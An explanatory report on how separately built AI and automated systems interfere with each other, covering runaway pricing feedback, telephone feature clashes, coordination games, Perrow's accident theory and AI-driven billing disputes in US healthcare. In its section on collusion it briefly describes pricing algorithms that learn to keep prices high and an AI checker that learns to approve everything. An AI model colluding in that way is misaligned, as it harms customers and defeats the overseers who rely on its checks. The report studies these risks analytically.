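# Separately developed AI systems: conflicting goals and failures of coordination across sectors

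## What is fragmented AI development, and why might it cause harm?

Fragmented AI development means that separate organisations build artificial intelligence (AI) systems for separate purposes, without designing or testing them together. Most AI systems are developed this way. A hospital buys software that flags patients whose condition may worsen, and an insurer buys software that reviews claims. Carmakers train driving systems, trading firms write algorithms that buy and sell shares, and armed forces commission tools that sort through surveillance footage. Each organisation checks that its own system works as intended. Once in use, however, one system's output can become another's input, and a system that passed every test alone may still cause harm when it interacts with others. How often this happens, and whether separate development is to blame, are open questions.

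### Basic terms

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. For example, a spam filter takes in an email and decides which folder it belongs in. A system's objective is what the people who build, train or instruct it set it to achieve. For a navigation app, this might be the shortest journey time. A system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, so a driver who asks the app for a route is its principal for that trip.

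An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards an objective with little human direction, such as an assistant that finds, books and pays for a flight. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes AI agents from "agentic AI", which generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a larger task. Fragmented development differs from agentic AI in that nobody has planned how the agents will work together.

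Coupling is the degree to which one system's actions change another system's inputs or the actions available to it. Two navigation apps that send their users down the same side street are coupled through the traffic, while a spam filter and a thermostat are hardly coupled.

An interaction failure is harm that arises from how two or more systems affect each other and that none of them would have caused alone. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, give an example from a dinner party. In the host's culture, a guest's plate should never be empty, and in the guest's, it is rude to leave food uneaten. Both customs were sensible, but the host kept serving and the guest kept eating until one of the two authors explained each custom to the other person. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that some hazards are likewise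 absent when AI agents run alone, and that tests of single agents cannot predict them. "Cannot" may be too strong. Anyone who knew both customs could have foreseen the problem at the dinner, but the host and the guest each knew only their own.

### Why organisations build AI separately

The most obvious reason for fragmentation is that buyers need AI for different jobs. They also hold different data. Privacy law restricts where patient records may go, and car companies guard their road footage as a commercial asset, so a hospital's system and anyone else's can seldom train on shared data. Suppliers differ too, as do approaches to safety. Medicine relies on clinical evidence, carmakers on crash tests and recalls, trading firms on loss limits, and armed forces on the chain of command. Each approach developed to judge whether a product or procedure is safe in its own setting. Regulators are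 mostly divided by sector as well.

Secrecy adds to the separation. Chiodo and Müller point out that there is no comprehensive register of deployed algorithms, that most companies would object to disclosing how theirs behave, and that an organisation may be unable to find out what else is operating around its system, even if it tries. Public information about AI agents is also patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely deployed agents, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries, and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the agents. A company would therefore have little information for predicting how its own agent would interact with these 30.

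Fragmentation also occurs within a single product's supply chain. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from a meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes, describes responsibility for agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can ensure reliability alone.

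However, nearly all the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so many products that look separate share most of their underlying technology. Heavy reliance on the same or very similar systems is called monoculture, and the danger is that they all fail in the same way. Monoculture is nearly the opposite of fragmentation, but the two can coexist when separate firms build untested combinations on the same models.

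### Manheim's classification of 2018

AI safety research had long dealt with single systems whose measured target differs from what their designers intended. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extended this to several systems at once. In Manheim's notation, each agent *i* has a goal, *G<sub>i</sub>*, but optimises a metric, *M<sub>i</sub>*, that only imperfectly represents it. Problems arise when other agents' actions change the relationship between the goal and the metric.

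In one of Manheim's models, each agent controls a quantity *x<sub>i</sub>* and uses it as its metric. The agents share a goal, which equals a constant plus the sum of all the *x<sub>i</sub>* if the sum is at or below a threshold *T*, and the constant minus the sum if it is above *T*. Suppose there are three fishing fleets, the threshold is 10 and the constant is zero. If each fleet catches 3, the total is 9 and so is the value of the goal. If each catches 4, every fleet's own metric improves, but the total rises to 12, the fish population collapses, and the value of the goal falls to minus 12. The fleets have no warning because none of them can see the others' catch.

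Manheim called this pattern accidental steering, and listed four more. In a coordination failure, agents clash "despite having potentially compatible goals", as when research groups whose work would benefit everyone spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done. In the other three patterns, an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model of the world, feeds it false or selected data, or takes control of the computers it runs on. Accidental steering and coordination failure matter most for fragmented development because neither requires ill will. Manheim stressed that such failures can occur when no designer intended to build conflicting systems. Manheim also described the failures seen up to then as "minimally disruptive", and expected worse ones only as agents became more sophisticated.

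### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The fullest framework came seven years later in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by 44 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It starts from the observation that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. The report sorts failures by whether people want the systems to cooperate and whether the systems have the same objectives, which gives three failure modes.

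Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite compatible objectives. Hammond and colleagues define it strictly for agents with the same objective, but allow for cases where objectives are nearly identical, such as two self-driving cars that both need to avoid a crash. The cars can drive on either the left or the right, as long as both follow the same convention. In a small experiment, the researchers trained one copy of a language model, GPT-3.5, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A further model described each traffic scene to the pair. Although both copies aimed to let the emergency vehicle through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without the special training. The result shows that shared aims are not enough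 to ensure coordination, but because the researchers deliberately trained the models on incompatible rules and the models were already old, it doesn't indicate how often real vehicles would fail this way.

Conflict is a damaging clash between systems whose objectives differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly opposed interests that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that someone could be made better off without making anyone else worse off. Wars and lawsuits usually qualify, since both sides could have reached the same settlement without fighting, and so does the emptying of a shared fishery. Hammond and colleagues also give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If every diner's assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty. Conflict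 in this sense requires interests that are only partly opposed, because when one side's gain is always the other's loss, neither can be made better off without making the other worse off.

Collusion is cooperation between systems at the expense of others. The standard example is rival sellers' pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high. This harms customers because the algorithms cooperate where the public needs them to compete. Agents with complementary interests can also collude. For instance, an AI system meant to check another's work might learn to approve everything.

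Only conflict, then, requires incompatible goals. Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will tend to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting each other, whereas greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly argues that common standards and protocols can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion need other remedies because they arise from the agents' incentives. It adds that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift into such behaviour whatever their safety training. That conclusion assumes that agents are utility maximisers, which always choose the action that scores highest on some fixed measure. It is far from settled whether AI agents built on language models behave this way.

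Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three failure modes: private information, effects that spread through networks, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, difficulties with commitment and trust, capabilities or goals that emerge from groups of agents, and security weaknesses.

### Opposed interests, poor objectives and mismatched interfaces

Talk of "conflicting AI goals" tends to conflate three problems. Suppose a supermarket uses one system to order milk and a dairy uses another to price it. The first problem is a difference between principals. The supermarket wants to pay less and the dairy wants to charge more, as they did before either bought any software. The second is an objective that captures the principal's wishes badly. If the dairy wants profit but tells its system to maximise litres sold, the system may sell milk at a loss. The third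 is a mismatch between technical interfaces. If the supermarket's system orders in crates and the dairy's system reads the number as bottles, the delivery will be wrong even though both companies stated exactly what they want.

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its principal really wants. Alignment addresses the dairy's badly chosen objective but not the haggling over price, because a perfectly aligned negotiator bargains as hard as its employer would. Hammond and colleagues state that aligning agents with their principals is not sufficient to prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

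Poor objectives are common in ordinary software. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that social media recommenders optimise for clicks, views and other observable signals, and so favour people's quick reactions over their considered judgement. One such system can do harm by itself, but its poor objective contributes to an interaction failure only when other systems respond to the resulting behaviour. For example, a rival dairy's pricing system might match the loss-making price.

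Mismatched interfaces are the easiest of the three problems to fix. An engineer can correct the mix-up between crates and bottles without asking either company to change its aims. A joint test would probably catch that error on the first day, but testing would not make the supermarket and the dairy agree on a price.

### Algorithmic collision and two claims about risk

Chiodo and Müller call harmful interactions between automated systems "algorithmic collisions", which they distinguish from collusion. The term covers any automated systems, not only AI, that interact without information about each other or whose operators do not know what else is running. They treat the interactions of AI agents studied by Hammond and colleagues as a special case. One of their examples dates from 2011, when two booksellers' pricing rules on Amazon pushed a biology book to more than $23 million because each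 rule took the other's price as its input. Manheim had used the same case in 2018, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses it again to teach students about collisions. The repeated use of this one incident over so many years suggests that there are few clean, well-documented examples.

Institutions have nonetheless taken up the concern. The Singapore consensus of July 2026 made "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles for managing AI agents, while noting that practice in this area is still being researched. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation warned in its *New Memo* that agents run by different actors bring system-level risks that current governance frameworks are not equipped to handle. Much of the supporting work is exploratory. Chiodo and Müller call theirs an early concept paper. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025)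 identified risks by constructing scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system, and said research on the subject was only beginning.

This literature contains two claims that need very different evidence. The weaker claim is that separately built systems sometimes fail together. One well-documented case is enough to establish it, and the Amazon book case comes close, although the sellers' rules were simple arithmetic and nobody was hurt.

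The stronger claim is that fragmentation across whole sectors is a major source of risk. Chiodo and Müller support something like it with a counting argument. Among *N* systems there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 20 systems make 190 pairs, and a fiftyfold increase in the number of systems multiplies the pairs by about 2,500. But the systems in a possible pair may not be coupled. A hospital's appointment software and a share-trading algorithm, for example, may never affect each other, and Chiodo and Müller concede that not all interactions raise the risk in the same way. To establish the stronger claim, one would need to know how often coupled systems fail, how much damage they do, and whether the damage spreads from one sector to another.

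One would also need to show that separate development caused the harm. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents with a common objective will perhaps most often be deployed by a single principal for one task. If those agents failed to coordinate, fragmentation between organisations would not be the cause. Principals with opposed interests might remain in conflict even if their systems were built together, and where products share an underlying model, the problem may be too much uniformity.

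Another doubt is whether fragmentation is a separate risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured survey of expert opinion, with 272 participants. One of them described multi-agent systems as more a catalyst of other risks than a particular risk on their own. On that view, fragmentation could make cyberattacks, market crashes or military accidents worse without adding a new kind of disaster, and counting it separately would mean counting some of the same harms twice.

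## How can systems that each work as designed fail together?

An interaction failure can occur even when every system involved works as designed. This can happen in at least five ways, none of which requires AI. The clearest real cases come from simple pricing rules and the telephone software of the 1990s.

### Runaway feedback

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers also offered new copies, one of them for $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the other seller's price as $2,198,177.95. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) described checking the page daily until both sellers' pricing rules became clear.

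Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Ten rounds raised the price of bordeebook's copy from $2,198,178 to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The news agency UPI (2011) reported Eisen's guess that somebody at Amazon had noticed the prices and corrected them by hand.

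Both rules had a plausible purpose. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to offer the cheapest one by a tiny margin. Bordeebook probably didn't own a copy and would have to buy one elsewhere to resell at a profit. It had far more customer ratings than most sellers, so it could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a seller they trusted. Either rule works well as long as something else, such as what readers will pay, determines the rival's price, but neither rule had an upper limit.

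In engineering, a system's gain is the factor by which it multiplies its input. If two systems with gains *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> feed each other, a starting value *p*<sub>0</sub> becomes (*g*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>*p*<sub>0</sub> after *n* rounds. The value grows without limit if the product of the gains is greater than one, and shrinks if it is less than one. The same test applies to the product of all the gains in a ring of three or more systems. Profnath's gain was below one, so someone who checked only its rule would have expected prices to fall gradually. But any bordeebook multiplier above about 1.0017 was enough to make them rise.

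A gain below one is not always safe either. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, their undercutting would have driven the price towards zero, halving it about every 200 rounds. A stable price needs something fixed outside the loop, such as a set amount in one seller's rule. Suppose one seller matches its rival's price and the other charges $10 plus 80% of its rival's price. The price then settles at $50 wherever it starts, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. Many useful feedback loops work like this, and Hammond and colleagues point out that feedback can dampen a system's behaviour as well as amplify it.

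Runaway feedback does harm when the loop's gain exceeds one, nothing caps the result, and somebody acts on it. The booksellers' loop met only the first two conditions, since anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy for the price of a meal.

### Competing commands to one device

Telephone engineers ran into a different problem once computers began to control the exchanges and companies could sell extra functions, known as features, on top of the basic call. In their research review *Feature interaction*, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) explain that different developers usually add features at different times and test each one in isolation.

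Call waiting lets a person who is already on the phone hear a tone and pick up a second call. Call forwarding when busy sends the second call to another number. Suppose a customer pays for both, and somebody rings while the customer is talking. The busy line meets the condition for both features. Call waiting requires the exchange to hold the new call on this line, while call forwarding requires it to send the call away. The exchange cannot do both, so one feature fails to do what the customer paid for.

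The clash is harder to spot when the features belong to different people. In another of Calder and colleagues' examples, one person's phone bars outgoing calls to a certain number. That person calls a friend, whose busy line forwards calls to that number. Either the barred call goes through or the friend's forwarding fails, and neither customer can see the other's settings.

Clashes between telephone features were common. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996), a researcher at the telecommunications company Bellcore, examined eight popular features, which form 28 pairs. Twenty of the pairs interacted, some in more than one way, for a total of 37 interactions. That rate is far higher than one should expect among AI systems in general, because all eight features acted on the same telephone call.

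The usual remedy is an order of precedence. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, describes a scheme that gives each feature for busy lines a priority, so that only the highest-ranked one acts. This keeps the exchange orderly, but the lower-ranked feature does nothing even when its specification requires it to act. Zave also stresses that some interactions are good. For example, a doctor calling a patient from home can show a work number instead of a private one. If the patient rings back, a second feature routes the call to wherever the doctor is. Banning all interactions would lose that benefit.

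The same clash can occur with physical machines. A room might have a heater that runs whenever the temperature is below 22°C and a cooler, from another supplier, that runs whenever it is above 20°C. Between 20°C and 22°C both run and waste electricity, although each would pass any test on its own. Commands that cancel out, or that a device cannot carry out together, do harm when nobody has decided which takes priority. A telephone company could decide this for its own network, but two suppliers with a customer in common may have no one to decide it for them.

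### One system alters another's data

A system can also interfere with another by changing the information the other receives, even when the two don't act on the same device. In one of Zave's examples, Carol has blocked all calls from Alice. Alice calls Bob, whose phone forwards calls to Carol. The forwarding feature replaces Alice's number with Bob's because Bob is responsible for this part of the call. Carol's phone checks the number, finds Bob's, and rings. The blocking feature worked as designed, but the number it checked no longer identified the caller.

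Systems that learn from data are especially exposed, because they rely on statistical patterns that other systems can disturb. Suppose a shop sells 10 kettles a week at $50 each, having paid $30 for each one. Its ordering system buys as many kettles each week as the shop sold the week before. The shop then adds a system from another supplier, which halves the price of any product with more than 50 units in stock. One week the shop happens to have 60 kettles:

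| Week | Stock at start | Price | Sold | Delivered | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $25 | 30 | 10 | −$150 |
| 2 | 40 | $50 | 10 | 30 | $200 |
| 3 | 60 | $25 | 30 | 10 | −$150 |

The shop is now stuck in a two-week cycle. Its average profit falls from $200 a week to $25, even though the ordering system correctly tracks sales and the discounting system correctly clears surplus stock. Sales used to be a good measure of demand at full price, but the discounts made them unreliable. If the ordering system also received the price at which each kettle sold, it could allow for the discount.

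Manheim describes a failure in which a system's own effects contaminate its later data. Software predicts more crime in a neighbourhood, so the police send more officers there, and those officers record more crime. The software is then trained on the new records, which seem to confirm its prediction. Manheim adds that such cases are especially hard to recognise when several systems interact, because it is unclear which system caused which effects.

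Distributional shift is a change between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Hammond and colleagues call the behaviour of other agents a key source of such shifts, and say that methods designed for a single agent often ignore that behaviour or treat it as a fixed part of the environment. Hospital prediction models can degrade each other's performance in this way. The danger is greatest when one system's action does not appear in the data the other receives, because the second system then cannot correct for it.

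### Incompatible conventions

The next mechanism can defeat systems that have accurate data and want the same thing. Two self-driving cars meet on a road too narrow for both. Each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the waiting car loses five seconds. If both go, they meet in the middle and lose a minute reversing out. If both wait, they lose half a minute before a passenger intervenes. The table gives the seconds lost by each car:

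| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | A loses 60, B loses 60 | A loses 0, B loses 5 |
| **Car A waits** | A loses 5, B loses 0 | A loses 30, B loses 30 |

The two good outcomes are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither car could do better by changing only its own action. Either outcome is better for both cars than a jam, but the table doesn't show which one to choose. If each car chose its action by tossing a coin, they would jam half the time.

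Two cars can solve the problem by following the same convention. Suppose company A programs its cars to give priority to the vehicle going uphill, and company B gives priority to the larger vehicle. When a small car from A, going uphill, meets a large car from B, both go. When a large car from A, going downhill, meets a small car from B, both wait. The rules agree in the other two combinations, so if all four are equally common, half the meetings fail. Neither company would discover this by testing its own fleet, because exactly one of two A cars meeting on a slope is going uphill, and two B cars agree whenever they differ in size.

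Hammond and colleagues explain why this problem does not arise in the same way in contests such as chess or two-player poker. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, a designer can in principle find a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, so the designer can prepare alone. When players need to cooperate, there may be a vast number of good solutions that are incompatible with each other, as in the road example, where going is right only if the other car waits.

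Two systems running identical software can still fail to coordinate. Zave describes a phone feature that calls another person as soon as both phones are free, and tries again after a short interval if the call fails. Two colleagues, Alice and Bob, both use it to call each other. When their phones become free, both features start at once, and each gives up because it finds the other phone in use. They then retry at about the same moment and fail again, although both phones are idle between attempts. A random delay before each retry would solve this, because one feature would eventually start first.

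Systems that share an objective and can communicate can coordinate fairly easily. One of them can announce what it will do, and the others can fit in with it. Hammond and colleagues observe that the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. Incompatible conventions therefore matter most when the systems have no time or channel for such a message, or do not recognise that they have something to agree on.

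### Opposed objectives

Better communication is less help when the systems' principals want different things. Suppose two rival retailers each use an AI system to set their advertising budgets, and each system's objective is to maximise its own company's profit. The two companies compete for sales worth $10 million before advertising costs. Each system can hold its budget at $1 million or escalate to $3 million. If they spend the same amount, they split the sales equally. If one spends more, its company takes $8 million of the sales and the other gets $2 million. After advertising costs, the profits in millions of dollars are:

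| | B holds | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 1, B earns 5 |
| **A escalates** | A earns 5, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B holds, A gets 5 by escalating and 4 by holding. If B escalates, A gets 2 by escalating and 1 by holding. A does better by escalating in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore escalate and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an arms race can have the same structure.

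Neither system made a mistake. Each had full information about the consequences of every choice and did what its principal wanted. Making the systems more accurate would only make escalation more certain. Two systems that chose by coin toss would land in each of the four cells equally often and earn an average of 3 each, more than the 2 each that two perfect profit maximisers would earn. The failure comes from the combination of incentives, which neither company's engineers can change alone. If an engineer programmed A to hold whatever B did, A's profit would fall from 2 to 1 and B's would rise from 2 to 5.

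A binding agreement, an outside rule or the prospect of meeting again can change the result. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and that each system holds until its rival escalates, then escalates for good. Holding throughout earns an expected 4/(1 − *d*). Escalating now earns 5 at once and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding is better whenever *d* is greater than one third. However, if one system misreads a seasonal promotion as an escalation, both end up escalating permanently.

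Some decision theorists make an exception for nearly identical opponents. As Hammond and colleagues explain the argument, a system facing a copy of itself can expect the copy to choose as it does. The only realistic outcomes are then that both hold or both escalate, and holding gives each system 4 instead of 2. Critics reply that choosing to hold does not cause the copy to hold, so escalating still gives a better result whatever the copy does. The dispute has some practical relevance to AI because many products run on the same few models.

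Others can gain when both sides lose. The extra $4 million in the example goes to whoever sells the advertising, and if the two retailers competed on price instead, their customers would gain. Opposed objectives are most dangerous when escalation destroys something of value or harms people outside the contest.

### Tight coupling, speed and stopping

Most interaction failures are harmless, as the fly book's price was. Whether a failure becomes serious depends largely on how quickly its effects spread and whether anyone can stop them.

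The booksellers' prices changed once a day and took ten days to rise about tenfold, so a biologist had plenty of time to study the rise and the people responsible had plenty of time to correct it. If both sellers had updated their prices every second, with the same rules and loop gain, the same rise would have taken ten seconds, and no person could have worked out what was happening before it was over. Hammond and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms towards trading systems that act much faster than the people overseeing them, and cite the 2010 flash crash in the US stock market. They expect more instability wherever more fast-moving agents operate.

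Either bookseller could have ended the price spiral alone by fixing its own price. In the advertising contest, however, a company that stops alone loses money, so both must stop together or a third party must stop them. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when the behaviour of interacting systems crosses set thresholds. These measures require someone with authority over all the systems involved. Amazon could have capped both booksellers' prices, but systems that interact outside a common marketplace may have no one with that authority. Pausing can also be dangerous, because some systems, such as aircraft in flight, cannot stop for five minutes as a trading system can.

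### Perrow's normal accidents

The best-known theory of how such conditions lead to disaster comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises the theory's two central ideas. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions between parts, which operators may not see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others. In Perrow's words, quoted in the essay *When Accidents Are Normal*, there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items".

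Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures combine in unforeseen ways and the effects spread before operators can respond. Adding safety devices does not guarantee protection, because they also add complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning inherent in the design rather than frequent. He argued that people should not build such a system if the consequences could be catastrophic.

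Perrow concentrated on accidents that begin with a failure. Dulac and colleagues note that accidents can also happen when components work properly but interact unsafely. All five mechanisms are of this second kind, so a theory of how failures combine covers only some of the ways separately built systems can go wrong.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) compare Perrow's classification of industries with their safety records and find a poor match. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. He rated manufacturing as simpler and more loosely coupled, but many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. He also rated mining fairly low, though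 it has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues attribute the mismatch to vague definitions and to treating a whole industry as if every design in it were alike. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred an industry's coupling partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

Another objection came from researchers of "high reliability organisations", such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations with good safety records, and argued that expertise, constant attention to small problems and willingness to learn can prevent the accidents Perrow thought inevitable. Leveson and colleagues are not persuaded by this either, arguing that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, follow strict procedures when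 they hand an aircraft from one sector to the next, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The carriers, which the researchers observed in peacetime, could delay or divert flights. If so, the safe organisations support Perrow's point about coupling but undermine the claim that accidents are inevitable.

Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, the use of backups. Designers can often remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. They can also limit the damage from an accident without predicting every cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship. However, loosening the links often makes a system less efficient.

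These criticisms make coupling look more like a design choice than something inevitable, but they apply only if someone can make that choice. Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft apart because they work under common rules that cover every boundary between sectors of airspace. When organisations develop systems separately, each controls only its own side of a connection. A hospital, for example, can build slack into its own procedures but cannot slow down the software of the insurers it deals with.

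## How do separate AI systems interfere with each other in healthcare?

In healthcare, AI systems can interfere with each other between organisations or within one. In American medical billing, hospitals and insurers use AI on opposite sides of payment disputes. In intensive care, one hospital may run several prediction models that influence the same patient's treatment. The evidence on billing is recent and concerns AI now in use, but much of it comes from organisations with a financial stake in the findings. The evidence on prediction models comes from a simulation that used older software.

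### One claim, from the doctor's note to the appeal

In the United States, a hospital or doctor usually treats a patient and then sends the insurer a claim, a bill that lists the diagnoses and services as standard codes. The code for an office visit includes a level, up to 5, and insurers pay more for higher levels because they represent more complex visits. For many expensive treatments, the doctor must first get the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation.

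Suppose a patient with diabetes sees a doctor about a painful knee and mentions feeling dizzy. An AI scribe, a program that records the conversation and drafts the medical note, includes the dizziness, which a busy doctor might have left out. A coding tool then processes the note and proposes billing the visit at level 4 instead of level 3. In widely used versions, a human coder reviews the proposal, but according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), newer tools may assign codes on their own. The hospital wants both tools to help it record and charge for everything it is entitled to.

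The insurer wants to avoid paying for more than the patient needed or the record supports. Its software may check the claim against the note, or against the bills of doctors with similar patients. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) describes a rule that the insurer Cigna introduced in October 2025, which automatically lowers many level 4 and level 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. The industry calls this downcoding. If the insurer lowers the knee claim back to level 3, the hospital can use AI to draft an appeal that points to the dizziness and the diabetes. The insurer may then use AI to review the appeal.

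AI tools are common among both clinicians and insurers. GAO cites a survey in which 28% of clinicians used AI for notes or coding in 2026, up from 21% in 2024. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* cites another survey in which 84% of responding insurers used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorisation.

Razia Hashmi of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of health insurers, said in a March 2026 article from the broadcaster CNA that AI tools operating independently can unintentionally cause friction. Some of the friction is deliberate, however. The finance chief of HCA Healthcare, the largest publicly traded American hospital chain, had described its AI as a response to growing denials and underpayments by insurers. HCA forecast about $400 million in savings from AI in 2026, and the insurer UnitedHealth forecast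 nearly $1 billion, although these figures cover more than billing.

### Cheaper rounds, but more of them

*Administrative AI* (2026) concludes that AI may reduce what a single organisation spends on prior authorisation but has not reduced the cost of the system as a whole. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology, published the paper in April 2026, after a January meeting of senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology developers, investment firms and federal agencies. Several participants described "bot wars", automated exchanges that multiply the messages about each request.

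These conclusions rest on a closed workshop whose rules kept speakers anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the experiences behind them. PHTI also cites published research, and finds no evidence yet that faster processing lowers the average cost per claim once the price of the AI is included. This does not show that costs have risen, and PHTI considers it too soon to tell whether the savings will outweigh the investment.

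The arithmetic of a rise is simple. One of the studies PHTI cites puts the cost of each submission cycle, in which a provider sends a request and the insurer reviews it, at $40–50 for the insurer and $20–30 for the provider. The midpoints add up to $70. The other figures in this table are hypothetical:

| | Cost per cycle, both sides | Cycles per request | Total for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
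| **Before AI** | $70 | 1.2 | $84,000 |
| **With AI, same number of cycles** | $42 | 1.2 | $50,400 |
| **With AI, more cycles** | $42 | 2.5 | $105,000 |

In this example, AI makes each cycle 40% cheaper, and both organisations could truthfully report that saving. The total cost still rises once the average request takes more than two cycles, even without counting the cost of the software.

Lower costs can cause the extra rounds by making weaker cases worth pursuing. *AI as administrative infrastructure* (2026) puts a medical practice's average cost of reworking a denied claim at $25. An appeal with a 10% chance of recovering $200 is worth $20 on average, so a practice won't appeal if it costs $25, but will if AI cuts the cost to $5. The insurer can also afford to question more requests when each question costs it almost nothing. As in the advertising contest between two retailers, each side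 responds sensibly to its own incentives, and both can end up paying more.

More appeals can be useful, though. PHTI reports that only 12% of denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme for older Americans, are appealed, and that 82% of those appeals succeed. People presumably appeal their strongest cases, so the remaining denials were probably mistaken less often. Some probably were mistakes, however, and easier appeals would help those patients get treatment. Prior authorisation also has the benefit of reducing medical and drug spending, by as much as 5% according to one estimate.

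### The Blue Cross estimate of $942 million

AI may also change how much insurers pay for treatment, though the most prominent estimate comes from a party to the dispute. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) estimated from claims for hospital stays that more intensive hospital coding had cost its member companies an extra $942 million over two years. Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* reports that the share of stays billed as medically complex rose from 37% at the start of 2023 to 40% at the end of 2025. Secondary diagnoses, which are conditions other than the main reason for the stay, accounted for $653 million of the total by moving claims into higher-paying categories. Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* reports more than 55,000 additional complex cases, at about $11,800 each.

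To judge whether the patients were really sicker, the analysts checked whether they had also received more treatment. At the hospitals where coding grew fastest, more bowel procedures counted as complex, but intensive care use, transfusions, repeat operations and lengths of stay were similar or lower. Diagnoses of anaemia after major bowel surgery also rose significantly, but transfusions did not rise to match. BCBSA's Luke Chalker took this as a sign that AI was finding more conditions to bill for, rather than that patients were sicker.

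The comparison makes unusually severe illness an unlikely explanation, but it cannot separate false diagnoses from real ones that doctors used to leave out. Mild anaemia often needs no transfusion, so a tool that picked up real mild cases would produce the same pattern. The fault would then lie with a payment rule that pays too much for those cases. Coding grew while hospitals were adopting AI, but the timing does not show how much of the growth AI caused. DHInsights made a similar point about BCBSA research published in March 2026, which suggested a connection between AI and higher costs but was not definitive.

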